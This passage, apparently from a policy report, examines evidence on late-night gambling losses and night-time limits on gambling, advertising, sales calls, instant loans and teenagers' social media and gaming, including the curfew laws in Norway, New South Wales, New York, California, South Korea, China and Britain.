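In Britain, a government-funded taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) connects this to Meta's agreement, still subject to court approval, to restrict late-night use by American teenagers, and asks who could independently check whether such measures work. The regulator Ofcom has stronger powers than researchers. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data, including how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). If those powers extend to rankings and viewing records by hour, Ofcom could compare day and night feeds without waiting for a platform to volunteer the data.

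## Night gambling and the limits regulators have set

Gambling is a useful comparison for late-night scrolling because operators record how much money each customer loses and when, and some governments already restrict gambling or its advertising at certain hours. British records show that people lose money faster late at night. This may be because people gamble differently when they are tired, because different people gamble at night, or both. There is little evidence on whether night-time limits reduce harm, and some players may move to unlicensed sites in response.

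### Losses after midnight

*Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* (Forrest and McHale, 2022) analysed a year of records, starting in July 2018, from 139,152 British accounts with seven online operators. It oversampled frequent gamblers, then weighted the results to represent all 10.23 million of the operators' active accounts.

Online gaming, which includes slots, casino games, bingo and poker but not sports betting, peaked around 10 p.m. On an average day, about 4,000 accounts were still in use for gaming at 2 a.m. Among sessions in which people played only slots, 10.8 percent, or more than 6.5 million a year, were late-night. A session counted as late-night if it began between midnight and 6 a.m., or if it began before midnight and ended between 2 and 6 a.m.

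Players lost money faster in late-night sessions than in sessions generally:

| Game and session length | Loss per minute, all sessions | Loss per minute, late-night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots, up to an hour | 68p | 76p | +12% |
| Slots, over an hour | 15p | 23p | +53% |
| Live casino, up to an hour | £1.20 | £1.75 | +46% |
| Live casino, over an hour | 71p | 94p | +32% |
| Virtual casino, up to an hour | 91p | £1.07 | +18% |
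| Virtual casino, over an hour | 64p | £1.32 | +106% |

The figures for all sessions include the late-night ones, so the true gap between night and day is slightly larger.

In a game of chance,

expected loss per minute = average stake × bets per minute × house edge

where the house edge is the share of stakes that the operator keeps on average. Someone who bets £1 ten times a minute against an edge of 5 percent loses 50 pence a minute on average. If they raise their stake to £1.50, they lose 75 pence.

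Larger stakes probably explain some of the faster losses at night. NatCen's *Patterns of Play Summary Report* (2022) found that British sports bettors also staked more at night. Forrest and McHale cite a study of online casinos in New Jersey, where the average stake was a fifth higher between midnight and 3 a.m. than between 9 p.m. and midnight. Between 3 and 6 a.m., it was one and a half times the evening average.

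A long night session does not always mean that someone has lost control. People who played bingo, casino games or tournament poker in late-night sessions of more than four hours won money on average. Forrest and McHale suggest that some of them kept playing because they were winning.

The definition of late-night also favours long sessions, because a session that starts at 11:30 p.m. counts only if it lasts until at least 2 a.m. This partly explains why about 32 percent of slots sessions longer than three hours were late-night, roughly three times the share for all slots sessions.

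In September 2021, researchers surveyed customers of two of the operators and matched 1,806 responses to the earlier account records. They used the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about the past year, such as whether people bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. NatCen's *Patterns of Play Technical Report 3* (2023) classes 21 percent of people who had used their account only for gaming as problem gamblers, compared with 6 percent of those who had used it only for betting. People who had lost more in 2018–19 were more likely to have gambling problems two to three years later.

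The survey results link later problems to spending and type of game, not to the time of day. They would indirectly support a link with night play only if night players lose more over the year as well as per minute. The response rate was low, at 10.9 percent.

### Who gambles at night

As with regret about late-night scrolling, average losses could be faster at night because different people are awake, even if nobody gambles differently. Suppose that most slots players lose 60 pence a minute and heavy players lose £1.40, whatever the hour. If heavy players account for 10 percent of playing time, the average loss is 68 pence a minute. If they account for 20 percent late at night, it is 76 pence. Forrest and McHale found these same two averages for short slots sessions.

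In Australia, the mix of players at gaming machines changes by at least this much. Roy Morgan's *Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine Late Night Play on EGM Player Behaviours* (2023) studied players in the pubs and clubs of New South Wales. NSW Government's *New study reveals impacts of late-night poker machine play* gives these estimates from it:

| Hours of play | Players with severe gambling problems |
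|---|---|
| 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 3.1% |
| 10 p.m. to midnight | 7.3% |
| Midnight to 2 a.m. | 12.1% |
| 2 to 8 a.m. | 22.6% |

A further 41.8 percent of those who played between 2 and 8 a.m. were at moderate risk. The pattern may differ for people who gamble online at home, since they don't have to be in a venue at 3 a.m.

The late hour may not have caused any of these problems. People with severe problems may play for longer, so more of them are still at the machines when others have gone home. *Gambling Problems Are Associated with Alcohol Misuse and Insomnia*, based on a national telephone survey, points to two other possible explanations. Someone who can't sleep may gamble to pass the time, and someone who has been drinking may take more risks at any hour.

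The British records contain the times and amounts needed to compare each customer's night sessions with their own daytime sessions, which would control for fixed differences between people. But Forrest and McHale note that even if the same people gamble more intensely at night, they may have planned to.

Gamblers' own rules would help identify unplanned losses. NatCen interviewed 12 online gamblers, some of whom set themselves limits such as "I'll finish by 9pm and spend a maximum of £30". Losses after a gambler's own deadline are better evidence of weak self-control than losses after midnight, because the gambler had decided in advance to stop.

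### Poker at the end of a long day

*Sleep or Play Online Poker?* (Hamel, Bastien and colleagues, 2021) came closer to comparing the same people at different times. For about four weeks, 23 regular players recorded their sleep and gambling, and 19 also shared their poker software's record of the hands they played. The researchers classed a session as sleep-deprived if it ended at least 16 hours after the player woke up. About a fifth of the nearly 600 sessions met this definition.

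The players' financial results were 0.1 standard deviations worse in sleep-deprived sessions. They also played more hands, averaging about 160 in a sleep-deprived session and 112 in a rested one (converted from the study's logarithmic scale).

Players also reported more "tilt", a poker term for a temporary loss of control. They were angrier and more likely to act on impulse, for example by playing without thinking about the consequences. But they scored about the same on questions about poor concentration, irrational decisions and taking more risks. Alcohol probably doesn't explain the results, since players drank in about 30 percent of sleep-deprived sessions and 32 percent of the others.

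However, the definition of sleep deprivation makes the results hard to interpret. It depends on when a session ended, so long sessions are more likely to qualify, as with the British definition of late-night play. Someone who was losing at 10 p.m. might have played until 1 a.m. to win the money back, in which case the losses caused the late finish. Sixteen hours is also a normal waking day, so a player who got up at 7 a.m. and stopped at 11 p.m. would count as sleep-deprived without having lost any sleep. The study is therefore better evidence that players do badly in long evening poker sessions than that lost sleep makes people gamble worse. Laboratory results on sleep loss and risk-taking are mixed.

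### Closing hours

The most direct limit is to stop people gambling at certain hours. This protects people whether they are tired, drunk or distressed, and nobody has to work out which. It also stops people who would have enjoyed a late game and not regretted it.

Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, relaxed its limit for the 2026 football World Cup by keeping its sports betting open at night. *Beers, bets and ballgames* (Sørheim, 2026) explains that Norway had qualified for the first time in 28 years and that the time difference put some of its matches after normal alcohol-serving hours. Local councils could also let bars serve alcohol through the night. *Advarer når både skjenking og tipping utvides* (Johnsen, 2026) reports a gambling researcher's warning that the combination could put vulnerable players at greater risk.

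Some of the strongest objections came from Spillavhengighet.no, the website of a group that runs self-help meetings for gamblers and their relatives. Its article *When criticism becomes a problem for Norsk Tipping* argues that the company made betting more available when the risk was greatest. People in its groups described night gambling, strong emotions, alcohol and easy access as causes of relapse, and many help services close at night. The group also objected to the secrecy of the decision. It asked about the company's World Cup plans in March and got no answer, then learned that the company had decided in January and that its application was closed to the public.

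According to the group, Norsk Tipping defended the night opening as a way to keep players on a regulated site, and pointed to its loss limits and its contact with players who seem at risk. The group replied that people move between regulated and unregulated sites anyway. Some customers had also asked the company to change their limits and remove blocks before the tournament, which the group took as a worrying sign that they were preparing to gamble more.

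*Slår rekord etter rekord* (Funderud, 2026) reports that 615,000 people had bet with Norsk Tipping during the tournament by July 6. That figure covers all hours, and interest in Norway's matches could explain a record on its own. It also doesn't measure how much customers lost, and the company said that one betting trend had cost it a lot of money. A better test would compare how much the same customers bet and lost at night, including on other sites, with and without the longer hours.

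Finland's state operator, Veikkaus, has applied a narrower limit by switching off its online slot games overnight. Slots seem a reasonable target, since in the British data they accounted for most late-night gaming and for about 70 percent of the sessions longer than three hours in which people played only one type of game. But people lost more than twice as much per minute in short late-night sessions of live casino games, so a switch-off that covered only slots would leave some of the most expensive games available.

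Australian states set shutdown hours for gaming machines in pubs and clubs. In New South Wales, the standard shutdown runs from 4 to 10 a.m. The state's figures show that a shutdown would affect a group with an unusually high rate of gambling problems, but that group may not include most people with problems. Suppose 1,000 people play during the day and 100 play between 2 and 8 a.m. At the estimated rates, 31 of the daytime players and about 23 of the night players would have severe problems. A shutdown that covered the whole night period would affect those 23 and 77 others. One that started at 4 a.m. would miss people who went home before then.

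The state of Victoria also made an exception for the World Cup, but a smaller one than Norway's. Pubs could stay open to show Australia's match against Egypt, which was due to start at 4 a.m. on July 4. They could also run their gaming machines late, but only until the scheduled start, according to VGCCC's *Extended trading hours during World Cup 2026* (2026), a notice from the state gambling regulator. Venues with a system that switches machines off automatically had to ask its operator for a later time.

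Section 175 of Ireland's Gambling Regulation Act 2024 allows for limits on the hours of remote gambling, which includes gambling online. These limits could apply to every licensed online operator rather than to a single state company. They don't take effect until someone uses the power to set them, and it is unclear whether anyone has.

Even a large fall in night gambling would not by itself show that closing hours work. Suppose a gambling site closes between midnight and 3 a.m., and a customer who usually loses £30 in those hours loses an extra £20 earlier in the evening instead. The operator's night-time takings fall by £30, but the customer saves only £10, or nothing if they also lose another £10 on a different site.

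### Advertising hours

Limits on when companies can advertise gambling usually aim to protect children, so they cover the hours when children are most likely to be watching. Ireland's 2024 act, for example, bans gambling adverts on television and radio between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m. A 2020 decree in Spain set a much longer ban, allowing most gambling adverts on television and radio only between 1 and 5 a.m.

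A rule like Spain's can greatly reduce the number of people who see gambling adverts while increasing the number of adverts seen by people awake late at night. Suppose a gambling company shows 240 adverts a day, evenly spaced, and each one reaches 100,000 people between 1 and 5 a.m. and a million people at other times. That makes 4 million views at night and 200 million during the rest of the day. If the company responds to the rule by halving the number of adverts and showing them all in the permitted hours, total views fall from 204 million to 12 million, but someone watching at 3 a.m. sees three times as many of the company's adverts as before.

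This could still be worthwhile, especially for children. But the people who remain exposed may be more vulnerable than average, as late-night machine players are in New South Wales. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has called for a night watershed, which would restrict adverts during the late hours that child-protection rules leave open. The two kinds of rule are compatible, since banning adverts until 9 p.m. and again from midnight would still leave companies three hours each evening to advertise.

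Broadcasting rules don't address personalized adverts, which can reach each person at a different time. The Facebook advertising model described earlier gave extra weight to what people had done 24 hours before. If someone clicked on a gambling advert at 1 a.m., such a model might be more likely to show them another at 1 a.m. the next night. A watershed would prevent this only if it covered online adverts.

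### Night play as a marker of harm

British licence conditions require online operators to monitor play, identify customers who may be experiencing harm and contact them. Operators look for markers of harm, which are patterns, such as frequent deposits, that are more common among people with gambling problems. NatCen recommends that operators examine late-night play more closely, even though its researchers could not separate the effect of the hour from differences between players.

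Online gambling suits this kind of monitoring because operators can link every transaction to an account. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, looked for signs of the nine official criteria for gambling disorder in the records of 982 customers. The records included hours of gambling, active days, deposits and contacts with customer service. Catania worked for Kindred, a gambling company.

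According to *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, several other studies have trained models to predict which customers will exclude themselves from gambling. It cites only two earlier studies that used such methods to predict self-reported gambling problems. The difference matters because self-exclusion is an imperfect sign of harm. In the British data, many people who excluded themselves had not gambled unusually heavily, and only 9.5 percent had lost £1,000 or more in the previous month.

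Late-night play alone would be a crude marker of gambling problems. If an operator flagged everyone who played between 2 and 8 a.m., and its customers were like the machine players in New South Wales, about 23 percent of those flagged would have severe problems and another 42 percent would be at moderate risk. The remaining third might be shift workers or people on holiday. A change in someone's habits, such as a first week of gambling at 3 a.m., might be a more useful marker than a fixed hour.

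An operator may also see only part of a person's gambling on a given night. In NatCen's survey, 60 percent of respondents had gambled with more than one online company in 2018–19, and 11 percent had used five or more other accounts. Someone who played on one company's site until 1 a.m. and another's until 4 a.m. would look to each like a much lighter gambler than they were.

Identifying people at risk helps only if the operator then acts. In the year NatCen studied, operators contacted 3.9 percent of account-holders about their gambling, mostly by email, and telephoned 0.13 percent. By comparison, a national health survey found that about 10 percent of online gamblers in England may have been experiencing harm. Among account-holders in the NatCen study who lost more than £2,000, a little over a third received any contact and 0.8 percent received a call.

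People usually gambled much less after a phone call. The calls may have worked, but people often gamble less the month after an unusually bad one anyway. Some may also have switched to another company to avoid more calls. NatCen therefore recommends more research before attributing the drop to the calls.

Customers can also limit themselves. About 2.5 percent of account-holders used a time-out, which blocks them from a site for a chosen period, such as a day. A third of them used it more than 20 times in the year. A time-out that blocked an account every night from a time the customer chose would fit people on different schedules better than a national rule.

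### Protection or marketing

A model that predicts when a customer will lose the most could help an operator protect that person or make money from them. Suppose a bonus offer costs the operator £3 and makes a customer 10 percentage points more likely to start a session. If the customer usually loses £20 in a daytime session, the offer brings in £2 on average and isn't worth sending. If they usually lose £40 at night, it brings in £4, a £1 profit. A marketing system that maximized profit would send the offer only at night. A protection system could use the same prediction to block offers at night and suggest a break.

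Operators might be tempted to use such predictions for marketing because, in the British data, the 10 percent of customers who staked the most provided 79 percent of revenue. A customer entered this group by staking £4,568 over the year, which roughly corresponds to the losses at which the risk of problem gambling begins to rise. NatCen stresses that many of these customers come to no harm, but operators could lose a lot of money if they persuaded everyone at elevated risk to cut back sharply.

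Forrest and McHale suggest that companies have a similar, strong incentive to promote casino games to people who only bet on sport, and vice versa. Customers who did both brought in £602 a year on average, compared with £135 from those who only bet. None of this is evidence that an operator has timed its marketing to the hours when customers have less self-control.

Investigators could look for such timing in operators' records. The data operators gave NatCen's project included the bonuses they added to customers' stakes in each 15-minute period of gaming. If the same customers received larger bonuses at night for the same amount of play, that would be a warning sign, though a general late-night promotion could also explain it. Investigators would also need to check when operators sent their offers, since a customer may receive one at midnight and use it the next day.

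In Norway, Spillavhengighet.no raised a more basic objection by asking whether the company that sells the games should also judge who is at risk and intervene. One answer would be to give predictions about vulnerable hours to an operator's safety team but not its marketing team. That would not be enough if the marketing team had its own model, because a system trained to increase spending could learn the same hours without any marker of harm.

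### Moving to another site

Closing one site might send players to others with weaker protections. NatCen's survey suggests many regular gamblers could switch easily, since most already used more than one company. For this reason, the gamblers NatCen interviewed thought strict limits would need to apply to all companies. They still saw some value in limits that people could get around, because the extra effort of switching might stop some gamblers.

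But gamblers don't always switch when one option gets worse. In April 2019, Britain cut the maximum stake on certain betting-shop machines from £100 to £2. In a later NatCen survey of people who had used such machines, 65 percent said the change had not affected their gambling, while 10 percent said they had started playing slots online. But account records showed no sign of a general move online. Among 34 machine users who also played online slots, 47 percent cut their online stakes by at least £25 in the following three months, and only 10 percent increased them by that much. The sample is very small, and the study covered only licensed sites, so it can't rule out a move to unlicensed ones.

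In July 2026, World Casino News' *Norway iGaming deposit limits tighten and offshore business grows* reported that measures such as tighter deposit limits at Norsk Tipping were pushing players towards foreign sites. This is weak evidence about closing hours, because a deposit limit can affect heavy gamblers at any time of day. The report also comes from a trade website, and much of the gambling industry would benefit from looser limits.

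A closure isn't necessarily harmful just because some gamblers switch to unlicensed sites. Suppose that 100 people want to bet at 3 a.m. If the state site is closed, 40 of them use an unlicensed site and 60 go to bed. If it is open, 90 use the state site and 10 use the unlicensed one. Opening the state site therefore moves 30 people to a safer place to gamble, but it also leads 60 people to gamble who would otherwise have gone to bed. It reduces total harm only if a night on the unlicensed site is more than three times as harmful as a night on the state site.

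## Night-time limits on calls, loans, alerts and children's accounts

Some laws restrict what companies may do at certain hours, whether or not the person affected is tired. For adults, these laws cover sales calls, debt collection and, in Finland, instant loans. Newer rules limit children's alerts, games and social media accounts overnight. Most of these rules aim to protect sleep, privacy or family finances, so few researchers have tested their effect on self-control. In a British pilot, teenagers under an evening curfew often reported sleeping better, but studies of gaming curfews in South Korea and China found little effect.

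### Calls and loans to adults

US telemarketing rules have long barred sales calls to people's homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 requires debt collectors to assume that the hours between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. are convenient unless they know otherwise. These rules are meant to protect people from intrusion and harassment, but they also stop sellers from reaching people late at night. Their effect on what people buy or repay is hard to measure because they apply nationwide, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

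The hours allowed under the debt-collection rule can vary by person. If a nurse tells a collector that she works nights and sleeps until 3 p.m., the collector should not call her at 10 a.m., even though that is within the standard hours. Both rules restrict only the company, so the nurse can still call a shopping channel at 2 a.m., just as a limit on notifications leaves people free to open the app.

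Finland went further in 2010 by delaying a transaction the customer had asked for. Companies there offered small instant loans by text message. If someone applied between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the lender could not pay out the money until after 7 a.m. The aim was to discourage people from borrowing on impulse at night, perhaps after drinking or to keep gambling. Finland also capped interest on small loans in 2013, so it is hard to isolate the delay's effect in later lending figures.

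Delaying a loan until morning does little harm to most people who still want it then. If 100 people apply overnight and 20 of them would change their minds by morning, the other 80 wait a few hours, though a few of them may have a real emergency. But the 20 benefit only if they cancel in time. If the lender pays automatically at 7 a.m., someone who applied at 3 a.m. may still be asleep. Requiring applicants to confirm in the morning would protect them better.

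A cooling-off period gives customers time to undo a purchase they have made. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most credit agreements and most purchases made online or by phone. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes, but it doesn't cover ordinary online shopping. These rights apply whatever the time of day, so they help tired customers equally at noon and at midnight.

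A cooling-off period only helps people who notice their mistake and act on it. A borrower who withdraws must also repay the loan, which is difficult if they have already gambled the money away. Cooling-off periods are of little use for late-night scrolling, because cancelling afterwards can't restore the lost sleep. To protect sleep, a limit has to take effect before or during the late session.

### Overnight alerts in New York

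New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts the notifications platforms can send to under-18s between midnight and 6 a.m. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), a local news report, platforms need separate permission from a parent to send alerts about personalized feeds during those hours. The act also requires parental consent for the feeds themselves. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that, at the launch of the final rules in July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul described the aim as "reclaiming childhood".

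The rules are due to take effect on January 25, 2027. They apply to platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20 percent of their time on such feeds over any six-month period, according to *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. These feeds consist of material that users share or generate. A companion chatbot that only holds private conversations would therefore probably fall outside the act, even if it messaged a teenager at 2 a.m.

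The limit probably also doesn't cover many of the messages that wake teenagers up. Inside Privacy lists private communications among the things that don't count as a restricted feed, so a friend's message at 1 a.m. could still make the phone buzz.

A limit for minors only works if the platform can identify them. The rules require age checks, with at least one method that doesn't need a government ID. Vielkind says one company, Verifymy, estimates age by scanning a face or checking where someone has used their email address. The platforms therefore have to collect information about adults as well as children.

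This is one of the objections from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, which sued in federal court on November 23, 2026. It argues that the rules burden adults who want personalized feeds and interfere with how platforms arrange speech. In *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, a NetChoice executive also objects that the state "doesn't need to replace parents". But the act lets parents allow both the feeds and the alerts. A stronger objection is that a platform must prove someone's age before it knows whether their parents get to decide.

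### California's blocked limits

California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024, but its night limits have not survived in court. They would have required platforms, by default, to hold back notifications to minors from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours. The law aims to prevent social media from interfering with children's sleep, learning and social lives, according to *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)* by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state in the case.

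NetChoice sued on November 12, 2024, according to the first ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). On December 31, the day before the law was due to take effect, Judge Edward Davila blocked its limits on notifications. He found that they probably infringed the companies' right to free speech, Missoula Current reported. He also blocked a default setting that would have kept children off the platforms at certain hours.

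In September 2025, an appeals court allowed most of the law to take effect, though some parts stayed blocked, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*. Meta, TikTok and Google then each asked Judge Davila to block the rules on personalized feeds. The judge refused in August 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the night-time defaults among the parts of the law that the court had already blocked.

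Courts in California have so far treated the limit on night-time alerts more harshly than the feed rules, although the alert limit is simpler to follow. A platform could hold its alerts until 6 a.m. without changing how it ranks anything, whereas the feed rules require a different product for children whose parents haven't consented. The judge accepted the feed rules because the companies had not shown that their feeds express a message of their own. A notification may be easier to see as the platform's own speech. New York's law contains both kinds of rule, and the court there doesn't have to follow the California rulings.

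### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

For a decade from November 2011, South Korea required online computer games to block players under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m., to protect sleep and reduce gaming addiction. Children could get around the block by playing on a phone, since the law exempted mobile games, or by logging in with a parent's identity number.

In 2018, Jiyun Choi and colleagues used national surveys of adolescents to evaluate the law and concluded that it had made no meaningful practical difference to internet use. Internet use is a broad measure, because a child who switched from games to videos would spend just as long online. It is still relevant here, since a curfew doesn't help children sleep if it moves them from one late-night screen to another.

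The law also affected children during the day. In 2021, Microsoft began requiring South Korean players of one version of Minecraft to be adults, because its account system couldn't shut out only younger players at night. Players protested, and in August the government announced it would abolish the curfew. It kept a separate system that lets parents choose when a child may play.

China has set much tighter limits. A 2019 rule barred under-18s from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and allowed them 90 minutes on an ordinary day. In 2021, the government restricted them to playing only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. That year, Douyin limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

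In a 2023 article in Nature Human Behaviour, David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule with records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China. They found no evidence that heavy play had become less common. The records didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. The study also measured total play rather than play at night, and its data predate the stricter rule. It is therefore stronger evidence about the first rule's effect on Chinese gaming overall than about whether curfews protect children's sleep.

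### Britain's midnight default

Under-16s in Britain will lose access to social media accounts from May 26, 2027. For 16- and 17-year-olds, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposes that platforms block access and mute notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. by default, with teenagers able to turn the limit off themselves. The government will put the necessary regulations before Parliament by May 2027, according to *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

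The main purpose is to help teenagers log off and sleep. DSIT cites Ofcom research in which 15- to 17-year-olds spent an average of 6 hours and 20 minutes online each day, and were online more than younger children between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. It also cites studies that link heavier screen use to shorter and later sleep. These links don't show that screens cause poor sleep, since people who can't sleep may pick up their phones.

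The government commissioned a pilot to see how limits might work at home. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, before and after a month of restrictions in May. One group had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., another could use each app for 15 minutes a day, a third deleted the apps, and a control group changed nothing.

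The curfew produced the most consistent reports of better sleep. Teenagers often described going to bed earlier and feeling less tired the next day. One 16-year-old said they used to decide to watch a few more videos and still be watching an hour later, but that this no longer happened. Families also found the curfew the easiest of the three limits to enforce, and many said it became routine within one or two weeks.

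Most of the curfew group didn't cut their total daily social media use by much. Many used it more before 9 p.m. or early the next morning instead. This could still help them, because an hour of videos at 7 p.m. takes away less sleep than an hour at midnight. Some switched to a tablet, a laptop or an old phone after the cut-off. The study restricted only six apps, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, so a teenager could follow the curfew and still watch YouTube all night.

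The results can't show how much sleep the curfew added. Savanta relied on what families said and didn't check sleep or phone records. It took preferences into account when assigning families to groups, and some families then followed another group's rules. Part of the trial fell during a school holiday.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, the security researcher Alan Woodward calls the pilot a feasibility study. Woodward notes that families who volunteer for restrictions are often those who most want to cut back, and that people tend to say yes when asked if a government programme helped. The pilot did have a control group, although Woodward says it didn't, but families weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

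The pilot's reports of better sleep may also not carry over to the government's rule, because the pilot tested a 9 p.m. curfew and the government chose midnight. A teenager who usually scrolls until 11:30 p.m. would gain up to two and a half hours of sleep from a 9 p.m. curfew but none from a midnight one. Someone who stops at midnight and gets up at 6:30 for school still sleeps for less than six and a half hours. DSIT defends the later start by saying that older teenagers go to bed later, and some in the pilot found 9 p.m. babyish.

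### How many people keep a default

The most common criticism of the British plan is that teenagers can switch the limit off. ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary, and TechRadar's *'Ineffective and useless'* calls this an easy loophole. But *Digital curfew is one step on the path to wider reform*, from the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, calls the default a sensible step.

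DSIT considered a compulsory curfew but rejected it because 16- and 17-year-olds are old enough to make more of their own choices. It also argues that one may be unnecessary, since people tend to keep default settings. In an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform, 95 percent of participants, including 16- and 17-year-olds, still had the protective defaults on at the end.

The experiment probably overstates how many people would keep a curfew, because nobody on a mock platform has friends in a group chat that is still active at 12:05 a.m. DSIT warns that people may behave differently on real platforms. It also cites a report from Meta that teenagers generally keep the restrictions on their accounts. But Meta has required users under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen those restrictions, while the British plan lets older teenagers loosen theirs on their own.

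Even an accurate figure for how many people keep a default could overstate how well it protects those it is meant for. Suppose that 40 out of 100 teenagers would use an app after midnight, and 16 of those 40 switch the block off. If no one else does, 84 percent of the group will have kept the default, but 40 percent of the late-night users will be unprotected, and they may well be the heaviest users. To judge the policy, Ofcom would need to know how much late-night use falls, as well as how many accounts still have the block on.

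It also matters when people can change the setting. A teenager who turns the block off on a Sunday afternoon may have thought about it, but one who does it at 12:05 a.m. is deciding at the time the default is meant to help with. The government could let users change the setting at any time but delay the effect until the next day. This would leave the choice with the teenager and, like Finland's loan rule, separate it from the temptation.

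### Platforms' own night settings

Some platforms already have night settings, especially for teenagers. In 2024, Instagram introduced a sleep mode for teenagers' accounts. From 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., it mutes notifications and automatically replies to messages. This removes one reason to pick up the phone, but the feed stays available, so the setting does little for someone already scrolling.

In 2021, TikTok stopped sending notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17. In 2025, it added a full-screen prompt with calming music for under-16s who are using the app after 10 p.m. If they keep using it, a second prompt appears. Users can dismiss both.

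Platforms have told DSIT that many users find bedtime reminders and guided meditations helpful, but users can find a reminder helpful without going to bed because of it. Platforms could check the effect with their own data by showing the prompt to a random half of users active at 10 p.m., then comparing how long each half keeps watching and whether they come back later that night.

### Hard limits, defaults and reminders

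A reminder is the easiest kind of limit to ignore. A 13-year-old in the British pilot said a screen-time warning worked for the first few days, but after a while they "just kept pressing ignore". Savanta reports that young people generally found such features ineffective. Reminders can also backfire, as the celebrity sleep videos did in China. Those videos were part of the feed, so the system could learn from people's reactions to them. A plain pop-up might avoid this problem.

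A default has more effect than a prompt the user can dismiss with a tap, because the user has to change a setting to turn it off. The effect is larger if the setting is hard to find or someone else has to agree to the change. New York's limit is stricter than Britain's in that a parent has to lift it, but it covers only notifications, whereas the British default would also close the app.

When a limit allows no exceptions, determined people look for ways around it. South Korean children used their parents' identity numbers, and British teenagers used spare tablets. Children also get around age limits. In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, cited by DSIT, 32 percent of children admitted getting past an age check. The most common methods were simple, such as entering a false date of birth or borrowing someone's account.

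A curfew that people can evade may still help if evading it takes effort, as with gambling limits. Someone who wants one more video at 12:30 a.m. may not get out of bed to find an old laptop. The pilot offers some support for this, since teenagers reported sleeping better under the curfew even though some switched devices. The South Korean results are less encouraging, perhaps because children could switch to a phone already beside them. A limit on one app or device is therefore likely to do less than a limit on everything within reach.

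No trial has compared the three kinds of limit at the same hours. Their order of strength is plausible, but a strict limit on six apps could easily do less for sleep than a default covering the whole phone. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, the engineer Junade Ali notes that results from a University of Cambridge randomized trial of daily limits were not yet available. The trial may show whether less social media use helps teenagers, but a daily limit lets them use their whole allowance at midnight.

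### What a fixed hour misses

A fixed hour is simple and suits people who sleep at the usual time, but self-control doesn't depend so closely on the time of day. The table shows how a block from midnight to 6 a.m. would affect three invented people.

| Person | Usual sleep | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Early riser | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Almost none, since the person is normally asleep |
| Student who is a strong evening type | 2 to 10 a.m. | Closes the app two hours before a normal bedtime |
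| Night-shift nurse | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Closes the app during work and opens it before bed |

Two small studies suggest that morning types have less self-control in the evening, so the early riser might have the least at 10:30 p.m. on a night when they stay up, but the block wouldn't help until midnight. The student may be alert at 12:30 a.m., and the block could take away time on the app that they wouldn't have regretted. The nurse is most exhausted at 8 a.m., when every rule described here would let the app send notifications and US law would let salespeople start calling.

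Fixed night-time limits also don't cover the day after a very short night, the period for which the evidence of weak self-control is strongest. If a teenager stayed up until 4 a.m. on a laptop, the block would have ended by the time they were at school. A night limit could still help by preventing the short night, but it doesn't help people who slept badly because of pain, noise or a baby.

Companies can also respond to a fixed window by moving notifications to the hours around it. If an app sends ten notifications a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a law bans them for the six hours after midnight, keeping the same daily quota means sending a third more in each remaining hour. A system that learns when people respond might concentrate them further. If teenagers rush to finish conversations before the cut-off, as some did in the British pilot, the system would learn that 11:45 p.m. is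 a good time to send an alert. A longer window or a lower daily quota would reduce this problem.

Limits based on time spent avoid some of these gaps. The British government plans to require chatbots to give under-18s regular breaks, though DSIT has not yet decided their length or frequency. Such breaks could interrupt a tired user at noon as well as at midnight. Like OpenAI's reminders, though, they would not interrupt a short conversation at 3 a.m.

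A platform could instead estimate when each person is tired and limit use then. This would fit the nurse and the student better than a national curfew, but the platform would have to track their sleep and, like a gambling operator, might use its predictions for profit. Letting people set their own hours needs much less data. If the nurse chose 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., the app would only have to store those two times. South Korea's remaining system gives parents a similar choice for children's games, and the US debt-collection rule already requires companies to respect the hours a person has told them are inconvenient.

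## Laws against manipulation and addictive design

A law against manipulation could protect an exhausted nurse at 9 a.m. as well as a student at 1 a.m., because it doesn't need to specify a time of day. Several such laws might apply to a system that has learned to exploit tired users, but most require a regulator to prove an effect that only the company can easily measure. The EU's Digital Services Act reduces this problem by making the biggest platforms look for risks themselves. The European Commission has used the act to criticise TikTok and Meta over children's use at night.

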